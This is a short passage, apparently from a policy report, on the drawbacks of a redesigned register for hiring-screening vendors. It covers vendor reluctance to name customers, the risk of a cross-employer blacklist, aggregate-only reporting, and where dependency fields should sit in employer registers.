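The redesign has drawbacks. The vendor may refuse to name its customers, and it has an obvious interest in a low estimate of how many people it excludes. Linking rejections across employers could also create a blacklist if employers could see the names of people whom everyone has rejected. The vendor or a regulator should therefore calculate the total and share only that.

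The dependency field would help a regulator only if employers had to submit their rows, because someone has to read the registers together. Within a single company, the new fields should be in the row itself rather than in a longer supporting record, because staff pass on the row when they merge registers.
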